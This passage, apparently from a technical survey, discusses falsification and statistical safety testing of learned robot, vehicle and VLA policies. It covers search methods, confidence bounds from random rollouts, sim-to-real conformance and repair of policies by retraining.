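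As with the language-model method described earlier, some of GLLMPro's success could come from recall, since its prompts kept the original signal names. Its poor results on several transmission requirements suggest that it was not simply recalling working inputs, but it may have recalled some of them.

For these reasons, and because many teams entered only some of the requirements, Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner. The results also provide little direct evidence about robot policies, because the contest's neural controllers control a magnet and a steam condenser from a few numbers, and none of its systems uses a camera.

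### A trained driving policy

In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues tested a simulated car steered by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. The car receives images from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The search places three round obstacles on a winding track. The requirement, written in LTL over finite traces, is that the car eventually reaches the end and never touches an obstacle or leaves the track.

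They ran each search 20 times on each of three track lengths. The table gives the average number of scenes tested before a violation.

| Search method | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 84 | 182 | 240 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 193 | 211 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 123 | 156 |
| Tree search | 57 | 96 | 110 |

The genetic algorithm combines and alters the scenes that came closest to failure. The tree search picks an earlier scene, usually one where the car nearly failed, and moves some of its obstacles. The guided methods measure closeness to failure with a separate, hand-written score and use the temporal-logic formula only to decide whether the car failed.

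With 20 runs per method, some of these differences could be chance. If every random scene is equally likely to cause a failure, random sampling's average is uncertain by about 22%, so its 240 scenes on the long track could easily have been 190 or 290. These results therefore don't show that the genetic algorithm is better than random sampling. The tree search's lead on the long track is large enough that it is probably real.

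The tree search also saves time within each simulation. When the search moves an obstacle near the end of the track, the car behaves exactly as before until its lidar detects the change, so the simulator can restart from that moment. On the long track, the tree search tested 54% fewer scenes than random sampling and simulated 65% fewer control steps. A VLA would probably gain much less from this, because a camera above a table usually shows every object from the first frame.

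### An adversary that learns to cause crashes

In the next experiment, the learned component is the adversary. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of controlling a car that tries to make the cars behind it crash. Those cars follow hand-written rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes. The adversary's goal, written in metric temporal logic (a relative of STL), is for two of them to eventually come too close to each other while the adversary always keeps its own safe distance.

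One method uses cross-entropy to choose settings for a driving behaviour written in Scenic. The other uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train an adversary that steers and accelerates freely. Chang and colleagues report the number of violations in 1,000 simulations, averaged over four repetitions. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Scenario and method | Violations in 1,000 simulations | Seconds per simulation | Seconds per violation |
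|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 7 |
| Single lane, SAC | 104 | 7.3 | 70 |
| Several lanes, cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 19 |
| Several lanes, SAC | 155 | 7.2 | 47 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that SAC is more sample-efficient on the multi-lane road, where it found more violations per simulation than cross-entropy. But cross-entropy found more than twice as many violations per second of computing there, and about ten times as many on the single-lane road. They don't say whether the 1,000 simulations include those SAC learned from. If they don't, SAC needs even more computing than these figures show.

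SAC's advantage is that its search isn't limited to a behaviour someone wrote in advance. Its multi-lane crashes also scored higher on a risk measure that includes impact speed (0.40 against 0.23), but cross-entropy's crashes scored higher on the single-lane road.

The study has no random baseline. More than half of the single-lane simulations under cross-entropy ended in a violation, so the chosen behaviour may cause crashes under most settings. If so, random settings might have produced violations nearly as often.

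### Vision-language-action models

In *VLAMotor*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026) directly compare their method for testing VLAs with random testing. The baseline, VLATest, generates scenes at random. VLAMotor starts with a pool of VLATest's scenes and uses the policy's internal activations to find the closest examples in its training data. It gives priority to scenes where those examples provide little support for the policy's chosen action. It then removes scenes that the policy represents similarly and runs the rest in simulation.

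Liao and colleagues used two tools, VLAMotor and VLATest, to test the policies OpenVLA and RT-1 on four tasks, such as picking up an object or putting one object on another. Each tool had 100 scenes per task and policy, or 800 in total. The policies failed in 723 of VLAMotor's scenes (90.4%) and 669 of VLATest's (83.6%).

VLAMotor needs 1.1 rollouts per failure on average, and random scenes need 1.2. When a policy fails this often, a better search cannot reduce that number much. VLAMotor improved the variety of tests more clearly. A measure of how much of the range of robot movements the tests cover rose from 64% to 83%, which helps someone who wants to find several different faults. However, VLAMotor needs the policy's training data and internal activations, and random testing does not.

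Neither tool uses temporal logic, and both count only failed tasks, like the VLA searches in the previous section. Such high failure rates also raise doubts about the scenes. π0.5 failed in 385 of the 400 scenes that VLAMotor chose for it, although it succeeds in nearly every rollout on many standard LIBERO tasks. A search for rollouts that complete the task unsafely needs scenes where the policy can still do the task.

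### Choosing a method for a given budget

At real-time speed, a hundred 26-second rollouts take about 43 minutes on one machine, and 1,500 take almost 11 hours. It is best to use the first few rollouts to test simple extremes, such as the stove at each edge of the reachable area or the lamp at its brightest and dimmest. In the contest, inputs of this kind caused speed-limit violations that 15,000 random simulations had missed.

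Random sampling is a sensible next step. If 3% of scenes cause a violation, 100 random rollouts have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. The rollouts can all run at the same time, and an engineer can later score them against other requirements. They are also useful if a guided search follows, since Ψ-TaLiRo itself begins with 100 random samples.

Guided search becomes worthwhile when violations are rarer. CRLFal needed 53 simulations on average for AT6b, while random sampling needed 472. Bayesian optimisation and tree search also outperformed random sampling on the driving policy's long track, though by smaller factors.

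A language model is most promising when the violation follows from the meaning of the signals, but any comparison with random sampling should include the time the model takes to respond. If each response takes 82 seconds, as GPT-5 mini's did on the transmission benchmark, and the rollout takes another 26, random sampling can run four rollouts in the same time. To be as fast, the language model would have to find a violation in less than a quarter as many rollouts, and in even fewer if random sampling uses several machines.

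If a paper doesn't compare its search method with random sampling, readers can't tell whether the method helped. They can also mistake a missing result for a failure. For the track where teams choose the input format, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list random sampling as never succeeding on six requirements, but according to Khandait and colleagues' 2025 report, nobody had run it there on four of the six, including the condenser requirement.

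In Mensah and Kress-Gazit's 50 ordinary rollouts, π0.5 broke the timed force rule for the stove button 12 times. Rerunning the standard benchmark therefore yields a counterexample about every four rollouts, which is hard to improve on with a guided search. Guided search would be more useful after the policy has been repaired and such violations are rare.

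## What it means when the search finds nothing

If a falsifier runs all its allotted simulations on the stove rule and every margin stays positive, the engineer still doesn't know whether any scene in the search space violates the rule, or how often the policy would violate it in use. Violations can exist but be rare. For example, some inputs violate the contest's speed limit, but none appeared in 15,000 random simulations.

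A guided search that finds no violation doesn't show that none exists, or how often the robot would violate the requirement in use. A violation may lie between the scenes the search tried, and because it picks scenes for their low margins, its rollouts don't represent the kitchens where the robot will work. In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) attribute the difficulty to this selective sampling, which also makes guided search fast.

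### Why convergence gives no stopping time

Some methods are certain to find a violation eventually. If violating scenes fill a share v > 0 of the search space, the chance that n uniform samples all miss them is (1 − v)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. This doesn't cover a violation at a single point, where v is zero. Simulated annealing has a similar guarantee if its temperature falls slowly enough. Pedrielli and colleagues class CMA-ES as a local method, which can get stuck in one region.

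The guarantee doesn't help decide when to stop, because v, the probability that a sampled rollout violates the requirement, is unknown. If v is 1%, 299 rollouts have a 95% chance of including a violation. If v is one in 100 million, reaching the same chance takes about 300 million rollouts. After 10,000 rollouts without a violation, 1% is no longer plausible, but one in 100 million is almost as plausible as before.

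A search that finds no violations could prove that none exist if there were a known limit on how fast the margin can change. If moving the stove by 1 cm never changed the margin by more than 10 N, a rollout with a margin of 30 N would rule out violations within 3 cm of that stove position. Enough such rollouts would cover the whole space. However, contact can make the margin jump, which violates the assumed limit. The number of rollouts would also grow exponentially with the number of parameters, as it does for grid-based proofs.

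### The limit from clean random rollouts

The policy's failure rate is easier to bound, provided the rollouts are independent draws from the conditions the robot will meet in use. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's residual risk as an average over the distribution of these conditions. If each unsafe run counts as 1 and each safe run as 0, this average is the failure rate.

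Call that rate p. The chance of n clean rollouts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n independent random trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n for large n. If the true rate were above this limit, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

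| Clean rollouts | 95% upper limit on the violation rate | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 12 minutes |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 5.8 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4.8 days |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1.3 years |

The times come from measurements by Mensah and Kress-Gazit on a desktop computer with an RTX 5090 graphics card. Each control step took 15.7 milliseconds (ms) for the policy, 7.2 ms for the simulation and 3.8 ms for monitoring, or 26.7 ms in total. At that rate, a full 520-step rollout takes 13.9 seconds, about half the time a real robot would need. A hundred machines could run the three million rollouts in five days. A faster simulator would give only a limited speedup, because the policy's computation alone would take nine months on one machine.

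Whether 0.2% is good enough depends on how often the robot does the task. At that rate, a robot that uses the stove ten times a day could break the rule seven times a year. He and colleagues cite one failure per 10,000 items as a threshold for large-scale deployment of manipulation robots. A robot at that threshold would break the rule about once every three years with the same stove use, and 30,000 clean rollouts would be enough to support a claim that it meets the threshold. For aircraft they cite one failure per billion flight hours, which is far beyond what this kind of testing can show.

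The calculation works for policies like π0.5 that act partly at random. Each rollout needs only a new scene and new noise, so scenes don't have to be repeated. But p is an average over scenes and noise, so a failure rate of 0.2% could mean that the policy always fails in one kitchen out of 500.

### Ways to spoil the calculation

The engineer has to fix the number of rollouts in advance. If the true violation rate is 0.2%, a block of 1,500 rollouts has a 5% chance of containing no violations. An engineer who discards every block with a violation and starts again has a 40% chance of getting a block without one within ten attempts, and the reported limit on the violation rate would ignore the failures in the discarded blocks.

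The engineer should count any violations found. One violation in 1,500 rollouts raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate from 0.2% to about 0.32%. If the engineer then retrains the policy, the count starts again from zero because the old rollouts came from a different policy.

Checking several rules on the same rollouts can also lower the overall confidence. With 20 rules, each with its own 95% limit, the chance that at least one limit is wrong could be far above 5%. Allowing each limit an error probability of 0.05/20 instead of 0.05 restores the overall 95% confidence, but raises the limit for each rule after 1,500 clean rollouts to 0.4%.

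Rollouts from a guided search can't count towards n, and neither can repeated runs of a fixed set of starting scenes. A benchmark designer chose LIBERO's standard scenes, so π0.5's 50 successes on the stove task put an upper bound of 5.8% on its failure rate only for scenes like those. It makes sense to run the guided search first, repair the failures it finds, and then draw fresh random scenes for the estimate.

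### Estimating the violating volume with Part-X

Part-X tries to get both a search and a bound from the same simulations. It models the margin with Gaussian processes, which, like the models in Bayesian optimisation, give each prediction an uncertainty, here a standard deviation. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Start with the whole search space as one box.
2. Simulate some scenes in each undecided box and fit a separate Gaussian process there. Use Bayesian optimisation to choose further scenes with low predicted margins.
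3. At many random points in the box, compute the predicted margin plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations.
4. If even the lowest of these values is above zero, label the box as satisfying the requirement. If even the highest is below zero, label it as violating.
5. Split every undecided box in two along a randomly chosen dimension, and repeat until the budget runs out or the boxes reach a minimum size.

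A predicted margin of 20 N with a standard deviation of 5 N gives a lower value of about 10 N, which is safely positive. With a standard deviation of 15 N, the lower value is about −9 N, so the box needs more work. Part-X also keeps sampling the boxes it has labelled and can withdraw a label. At the end, it estimates the violating volume, which is how much of the search space breaks the requirement.

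Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 whose autopilot must avoid the ground for 15 seconds. The search varied three starting angles. From a starting altitude of 2,300 feet, Part-X estimated a violating volume of 0.000687, compared with 0.000679 from 250,000 uniform samples. From 2,338.4 feet, Part-X found a violation in four of 50 runs, while uniform sampling found none. From 2,338.5 feet, neither method found a violation, but Part-X still gave an upper limit slightly above zero, which is appropriate because violations were found from only 0.1 feet lower.

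### Zero volume, ten violations

The contest results are much less encouraging. Khandait and colleagues report 95% intervals from Part-X for the share of the search space that violates each requirement, but decline to analyse them in depth. We can check these intervals against random sampling. If random sampling needs 74 simulations on average to find a violation, violating inputs should fill roughly 1/74 of the space. The table compares the two for the track with a fixed input format, where every method searches the same space.

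| Requirement | Part-X's interval | Share suggested by random sampling | Part-X runs that found a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in second gear for 2.5 s (AT52) | 0 to 0 | 1.3% | 10 of 10 |
| Spacing of all five cars (CCx) | 0 to 0 | 0.07% | 10 of 10 |
| Lasting gap between cars (CC4) | 0 to 0 | none in 15,000 | 0 of 10 |
| Speed limit (AT1) | 0 to 0.056% | none in 15,000 | 10 of 10 |
| Slow engine, below 35 mph (AT6a) | 5.8% to 19.4% | 0.6% | 10 of 10 |
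| Last two cars within 40 units (CC1) | 28.3% to 88.6% | 6% | 10 of 10 |

For CC4, Part-X found no violation and gave an interval of exactly zero for the violating share of the space, but CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in eight of ten runs. The violating region may be so small that its estimated share rounds to zero. That can't explain the interval for AT52, where Part-X found a violation in every run and random sampling suggests that more than 1% of the space is violating. The interval can also be too high. For AT6a and CC1, even its lower end is several times the share that random sampling suggests.

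Part-X did well as a search method, finding a violation of the speed limit in every run after about 31 simulations. However, an engineer shouldn't rely on the interval it reports.

The F-16 result is also odd, because Part-X again found no violations and reported a range of zero to zero, while other entries reported violations in all ten runs. The contest's separate check doesn't support the F-16 model yet, so a difference in set-up could explain the discrepancy.

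### What a model-based bound assumes

Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on how much volume Part-X mislabels, assuming that the system is deterministic and that the margin is smooth within each region in some collection. They also assume that the first samples in a box produce a model that passes a cross-validation check. They treat the model's settings as known, although the tool estimates at least some of them from the samples.

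Gear requirements fit these assumptions poorly because their margins stay flat and then jump, so a smooth model fitted to the flat part can give a wrong estimate with high confidence. In the original F-16 tests, the confidence limits came from the spread between repeated runs. If every run produces the same wrong estimate, the spread is zero and so is the width of the interval. This probably explains the contest entries with intervals from zero to zero, though Khandait and colleagues don't confirm it.

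A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence when the search space has many dimensions. The five-car problem has 40, because each input consists of 20 throttle values and 20 brake values. Part-X was limited to 2,000 simulations and ran at least 20 in each undecided box, so it could examine about 100 boxes at most. Halving each of the 40 ranges once would produce over a trillion boxes. Pedrielli and colleagues leave higher dimensions and random systems to later work, and a VLA in a cluttered kitchen is both high-dimensional and random.

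Even a correct volume for the failing region equals the probability of failure in use only if every scene in the search space is equally likely. In the earlier invented example, the policy broke the rule whenever the stove was within 2 cm of the point (4, 3), a region that covers almost 9% of the search space. The violation rate is below 0.1% if fitters place stoves around the centre with a standard deviation of 1 cm in each direction, but 86% if they place them around (4, 3) with the same spread.

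### Sampling rare failures on purpose

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate in deployment while running more rollouts on risky scenes. It corrects for this oversampling by weighting each scene by its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose 1% of kitchens are dim, and the policy breaks the rule in 10% of dim kitchens and never in bright ones. The true violation rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary rollouts would contain about one violation. If the engineer makes half of the 1,000 test scenes dim, about 50 rollouts will violate the rule. Each dim scene has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%. This estimate varies much less between repeated tests because it is based on about 50 violations instead of one.

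The estimate can be wrong when the policy fails in a way the engineer didn't anticipate. For example, if the policy also fails with shiny pots but the test scenes never include them, no weighting can account for those failures. If the scenes include shiny pots very rarely, a single such failure gets an enormous weight and the estimate jumps.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, guard against this by mixing two sources of scenes. They draw a fraction α from a region where a model predicts failures and the rest from the ordinary distribution, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). This lets them prove an upper limit that holds with probability at least 1 − β:

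limit = Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

Z̄ is the average weighted failure, V is the variance of the weighted failures across samples, and N is the number of rollouts. When sampling concentrates well on the failures, V is small and the limit is tight.

The test with an STL formula used a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a band of heights. With a million samples and β of one in a million, the upper limit on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from the standard method for ordinary random samples. The true failure rate was about 1.37%. The improvement is small, and a failure rate above 1% isn't rare. The learned region also missed some of the failures, which the mixture is designed to handle.

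If the search finds no violations, this formula gives a looser upper limit than plain random sampling. Z̄ and V are then zero, so only the last term remains. For 1,500 rollouts, α = 0.15 and 95% confidence, the limit is 0.68%, more than three times the 0.2% from the simple calculation. Importance sampling with this bound is therefore useful for policies with known, rare failures, but not when the search has found none.

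Splitting reaches rare failures in stages. Suppose the margin falls below 60 N in one rollout in ten. The engineer saves the simulator's state when each of those rollouts crosses 60 N, then continues copies of it with new random noise. If the margin falls below 20 N in one copy in ten, and one in ten of those violates the requirement, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. With six such stages, the engineer can estimate a rate of one in a million from thousands of rollouts instead of millions.

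Splitting needs a simulator and a policy whose states can be saved, and enough randomness after the split for the copies to behave differently. It also needs a margin that falls gradually. If a finger goes from no contact to 300 N in one step, there is no intermediate level at which the engineer could make copies. And if the early stages miss one route to failure, the later ones can't recover it.

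### Proving part of the space and testing the rest

Engineers can also get more from a limited number of rollouts by not simulating scenes that a proof already covers. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this, built on the scene language Scenic. The engineer divides the system into components and writes a contract for each, stating what the component guarantees and under which assumptions. Proofs, tests or outside evidence can support a contract, and the tool combines them into one lower bound for the whole system.

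Vin and colleagues' first example is a car that brakes automatically. It measures the distance ahead with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median reading. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy when the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's when there is no rain or snow. If both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median must be accurate too, however wrong the camera is. They proved this in the proof checker Lean. The proof covers 35% of the scenes, and the tool runs its simulations on the other 65%.

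| Example (8 hours of testing) | Testing the whole system | Proofs and testing | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car: probability of keeping its distance | at least 91.55% | at least 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone: probability of flying correctly along a wall | at least 99.61% | at least 99.81% | 99.9% |

For the drone, proofs and assumptions cover 53% of the scenes, so the tool can get through about twice as many scenes in the same time. This lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.39% to 0.19%. Vin and colleagues wrote the braking proofs by hand, which took significant time, while the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

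When a system needs two contracts to hold at once, the tool adds their maximum failure probabilities. If one component works with probability at least 99% and the other with at least 97%, both work with probability at least 96%. The tool multiplies the confidence levels, which assumes that the evidence for one contract is independent of the evidence for the other. In the braking example, the 99% for the brakes and the sensor guarantees are assumptions, so the result depends on their being correct.

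A VLA offers fewer places to apply this, because a single network produces most of the robot's behavior and we cannot yet prove properties of that network. The software around it is more promising. If a simple controller provably limits the arm's force whenever its force sensor works, simulation could concentrate on scenes where the sensor might fail.

### What coverage measures add

Engineers also report how much a set of tests covered. This can expose gaps, but it gives no failure rate.

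Parameter coverage is the share of the search space that lies close to some tested scene. It can be complete even if the arm missed the stove button in every rollout, which left the force rule untested. Trajectory coverage would reveal this gap, because it measures which positions, speeds and contacts the robot reached. VLAMotor's measure of robot movements is one example. Choosing the full range to measure against is difficult, because many positions an arm could reach are irrelevant to the task.

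Combination coverage suits conditions that come in distinct kinds, such as the type of pot or the wording of the instruction. Ten conditions with three options each give 59,049 possible scenes, but 14 well-chosen scenes can include every pair of options. Those few scenes can reveal, for example, that a policy fails with a steel pot under a dim lamp. If the failure also requires a particular instruction, they may well miss it, because 14 scenes can include at most about half of all three-way combinations. One run per scene is also weak evidence when the policy acts partly at random.

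Pedrielli and colleagues note that a search that finds no violation is hard to interpret, even when a coverage measure guided it. These measures are probably best used to decide what to test next.

### Outside every bound

All these results apply only to the simulated distribution. If no simulated kitchen contains a wine glass, three million rollouts without a violation provide no evidence about wine glasses. An engineer can add glasses once someone thinks of them, but can't learn from the calculation that they are missing.

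Human behaviour poses a related problem because it depends on what the robot does, so there may be no fixed distribution to sample from. He et al. suggest treating such behaviour as adversarial, within limits set by law and knowledge of the setting, and evaluating the robot against reasonable worst cases. This avoids the need for an unknown probability, but requires a judgement about which cases are reasonable.

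Errors in the simulator can also hide risk, and He and colleagues warn that testing in simulation may underestimate it. More rollouts don't help, because they only tighten the bound on the simulator's failure rate, which may differ from the robot's.

A bound applies only to the requirement as written, so a bound based on the benchmark's success check would not cover π0.5's hard presses on the stove button.

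## Confirming a counterexample and repairing the policy

Suppose a falsifier reports that π0.5 pressed the stove button with 165 N of force for a full second, which gives the timed force rule a margin of −25 N. In the scene, the stove is 4 cm left of its usual place, the lamp is dim, the button is stiff and the pot stands near the table's edge. Before retraining the policy, the engineer must find out whether the fault lies in the policy, the simulator, the search space or the requirement, because each needs a different fix.

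### Checking the rollout in simulation

The engineer first replays the rollout with the same scene and random seed. If the trace differs, something the engineer does not control is affecting the run, such as the order in which a graphics card adds numbers. The engineer then keeps the scene and changes the policy's random noise. A scene in which the policy breaks the rule in 18 of 20 reruns is much easier to study, and to confirm on a real arm, than one in which it does so once.

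The engineer should also change the simulator's numerical settings. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)* (2015) describes two models that differed only in their solver, the routine that advances the equations of motion, yet behaved differently enough to violate requirements on settling time. If the 165 N press drops to 120 N when the physics step is halved, the violation probably comes from the solver.

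The next step is to check the inputs. Every parameter must be within its allowed range, objects must not overlap at the start, and any other agent in the scene must behave acceptably. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026) build this last condition into their search in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*. Their falsifier steers a second ship to make a ship controlled by the learned policy break the traffic rules at sea, but the second ship must obey those rules too. It must hold its course and speed when it has right of way. They use only one such ship because with several, the rules can conflict and leave the policy no legal option.

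To check whether the violation is isolated, the engineer might move the stove by 1 mm and then 5 mm in each direction, and make similarly small changes to the other parameters. If most of these neighbouring scenes also break the rule, the failure covers a range of scenes that could easily include a real kitchen. If none does, a contact artefact is more likely, though a real finger can also catch the rim of a button. Someone who installs stoves can judge whether the scene could occur. If it could not, the search space needs a tighter limit.

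To find the cause, the engineer can return each parameter to its usual value in turn:

| Change to the failing scene | Force held for one second |
|---|---|
| None | 165 N |
| Pot back in its usual place | 165 N |
| Lamp at normal brightness | 163 N |
| Normal button stiffness | 150 N |
| Stove back in its usual place | 90 N |

In this invented example, the stove's position is necessary for the violation, and the stiff button makes it worse. Undoing changes one at a time can miss causes that are each sufficient on their own. If a dim lamp and a stiff button would each cause the violation, undoing only one leaves the violation in place, so both look harmless. Adding each change on its own to the normal scene would reveal them.

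A search can also favour small changes from the start. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches for object shapes that make a policy fail. It moves a few points on a digital model of the object, bends the surface smoothly to follow, and tests each new shape in simulation. Across 22 household objects, the worst shapes it found cut grasping success by an average of 76% relative to the original objects. With a limit on how far the points could move, the cut was still 58%. Finding out why a shape causes failure still takes manual analysis.

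### Reproducing it on the robot

For the stove, a safe test is to mount the button on a force sensor, keep people out of reach and start from a scene that passes in simulation. The engineer then moves the stove in small steps towards the failing position. If the violation occurs in 30% of runs both in simulation and on the real arm, ten attempts have a 97% chance of showing it at least once. A counterexample that involves hitting a person has to be tested in simulation or with a dummy.

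The robot also needs a way to measure the violation. Fan and colleagues examined the nine signals their safety clauses use. A typical arm can measure three directly, including joint torque. Five need calibration, and one, the movement of bystander objects, needs cameras or other external tracking. An arm with torque sensors in its joints can estimate the force at its finger. The low-cost SO-101 arm in their hardware trial has no such sensors, so they could not score any force clause on it.

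If the real arm presses at 90 N in the failing scene, the counterexample was false, perhaps because the simulated button is too stiff. The opposite error is harder to notice because engineers replay only failing scenes on the robot. If the simulated button is too soft or the impact is smoothed, a rollout can pass in simulation even though the real arm would violate the requirement. To find these missed violations, engineers also have to run scenes on the robot that passed in simulation.

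### When a simulated margin carries over

Conformance measures how similarly two systems behave, and it can be used to transfer a result from one to the other without repeating every rollout. As shown earlier, a formula's margin changes by no more than its predicates do. So if the real contact force always stays within 30 N of the simulated force, a simulated margin of 50 N guarantees at least 20 N on the real arm. By the same bound, a simulated margin of −45 N would mean a real violation, but the −25 N counterexample could pass by 5 N on the real arm.

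Comparing the two forces moment by moment is too strict for contact. In two otherwise identical presses, if the real finger reaches the button 0.05 seconds late, the simulated force may be 150 N while the real force is still zero. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) allows for such differences with two tolerances, ε for value and τ for time. For every reading in one trace, the other trace must contain a reading within ε of it, no more than τ earlier or later.

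Because of the force and time tolerances, ε and τ, the engineer has to test a stricter rule in simulation than the one the robot must meet. With ε = 30 N and τ = 0.1 seconds, each simulated dip below 110 N has a matching real dip below 140 N, up to 0.1 seconds before or after it. If the simulated force dips below 110 N at least once in every 0.3 seconds, the real force drops below 140 N at least once in every 0.5 seconds, as the stove rule requires. The simulated force must also stay below 250 N throughout to cover the rule's other limit.

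All this depends on knowing ε and τ. The tool in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric (full version)* searches for inputs that drive two systems as far apart as possible. The largest distance it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

Another approach is to run random scenes both in simulation and on the robot. If the engineer fixes the tolerances in advance and 50 such pairs all stay within them, up to 5.8% of pairs could still exceed them, by the calculation for clean rollouts in the previous section. If 1,500 simulated rollouts also pass the stricter rule, at most 0.2% of simulated rollouts break it. Adding the two gives a limit of 6.0% on real violations, with 90% confidence. But 50 clean runs on the robot would have given a limit of 5.8%, with 95% confidence, without a simulator. The conformance argument is only worth using when the distance comes from better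 evidence than a few dozen paired runs, such as a well-tested model of the machine.

Such evidence is hard to get for contact, because a one-millimetre position error can make the force jump, as it can during a search. Friction and stiffness also vary between stoves and change with wear.

An engineer can measure how much a real camera image differs from a rendered one, but there is no known limit on how much that difference changes a VLA's actions. A reflection that covers few pixels might shift the grasp by a centimetre, and the shifted arm then changes every later image. With a policy like π0.5, even two runs of the same simulated scene can differ by more than the tolerance. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) extends conformance to systems that behave randomly, and compares them only on the requirements of interest instead of matching every execution. This suits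 such policies better but still requires data from the real robot.

### Evidence from real robots

Researchers mostly test transfer directly. Goel and colleagues 3D-printed four of the shapes that had caused failures in simulation. One arm had to insert two versions of a USB plug into a socket, with 40 trials per version. A different arm had to grasp the other two shapes, a mustard bottle and a screwdriver, with 20 trials each.

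| Object | Original shape, real arm | Failing shape, real arm | Failing shape, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug, first shape | 90% | 22.5% | 25% |
| Plug, second shape | 90% | 55% | 45% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | – |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | – |

All four shapes also caused many more failures on the real arms, and the plug results were close to the simulated ones. This is good evidence that a simulator can find real faults even when the task depends on millimetres of contact, but it comes from only four shapes, and Goel and colleagues caution that transfer may not hold for every task. They also did not print any shapes that had passed in simulation, so the trials provide little evidence about failures the simulator misses. The trials measured task success rather than a temporal-logic margin, and a simulation can correctly predict whether a plug goes in but get the force wrong.

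Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, tried to establish safety before using the hardware. They trained two policies to balance a pole on a moving cart and two to fly a quadrotor. They trained one policy in each pair with random noise added to its observations and actions. Once a policy handles all its training scenarios, their method tests it on new ones drawn at random. The test stops when it finds violations or has enough clean runs to show, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of scenarios fail, which takes 459 clean runs by the earlier formula. The method adds any violations to the training set, retrains the policy, and restarts the count with new scenarios. After a policy passes, the method widens the range of starting states and repeats the process.

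Restarting the test with new scenarios avoids testing a repair on the failures used to make it. But repeated attempts weaken the 99% confidence, as they did for clean rollouts. Across 20 faulty policies, the chance that at least one passes by luck could be as high as 18%.

The final policies worked on the real cart and the real quadrotor, even with a powerful fan blowing at them. The early policies had passed the same statistical test on a smaller range of starting states, but one of the two cart policies failed to stabilise the pole. Neither of the two quadrotor policies completed its course in a second, more detailed simulator, and one crashed. So a limit of 1% in one simulator did not ensure success even in another, perhaps partly because the course took the quadrotor outside the tested states.

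Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified range is essential for transfer. That may be right, but the final policies had also received more training, and the comparison does not separate the effects of the two. Both systems used measured positions and speeds, so the results do not show whether the method would transfer for a policy that uses camera images.

### Repair by retraining

Once a counterexample is confirmed, the usual repair is to train the policy on it or on similar scenes. Goel and colleagues trained the plug policy further on each failing shape together with the original one. Müller and colleagues included counterexamples in training from the start. In *SAFE-SMART*, Sanano, An and colleagues (2025) score 100 rollouts against STL rules, and the designers then change the reward to penalise the violations and retrain the policy. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 to favour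 its own safe successes over its unsafe ones.

| Repair | Tested on | Target of the repair | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, first plug shape, real arm | The shape used in training | Insertion: 22.5% → 90% | Original plug: 90% → 85% |
| Müller and colleagues, with CMA-ES | New random encounters | Rule kept when it applied: 78.3% → 90.0% | Goal reached: 75.1% → 45.6% |
| Sanano and colleagues, racing game | The track used in training | Stayed on track: 8% → 99% | Lap within time limit: 86% → 100% |
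| Fan and colleagues, π0.5 | New starting states, same ten tasks | Safe rollouts: 85.0% → 90.8% | Task completed: 99.5% → 98.7% |

The plug repair transferred to the real arm without further training. The drop from 90% to 85% in 40 trials could easily be chance. The results for each retrained policy cover only its own failing shape and the original plug, so they don't show whether it would work on a third shape.

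Repairing a policy can reduce its task success, as the ship example shows. The rule applies when a possible collision course lasts for a minute. The ship controlled by the learned policy must then turn by at least 20° within 75 seconds and remove the risk of collision within 150 seconds. In each round of training, the falsifier takes 16 starting situations and tries up to 320 courses for the other ship in each. It first looks for a course that makes the rule apply, then for one that makes the policy break it. The results go into a pool of 1,024 training scenarios, where new ones replace the oldest. The "before" figures in the table come from policies trained only on random encounters.

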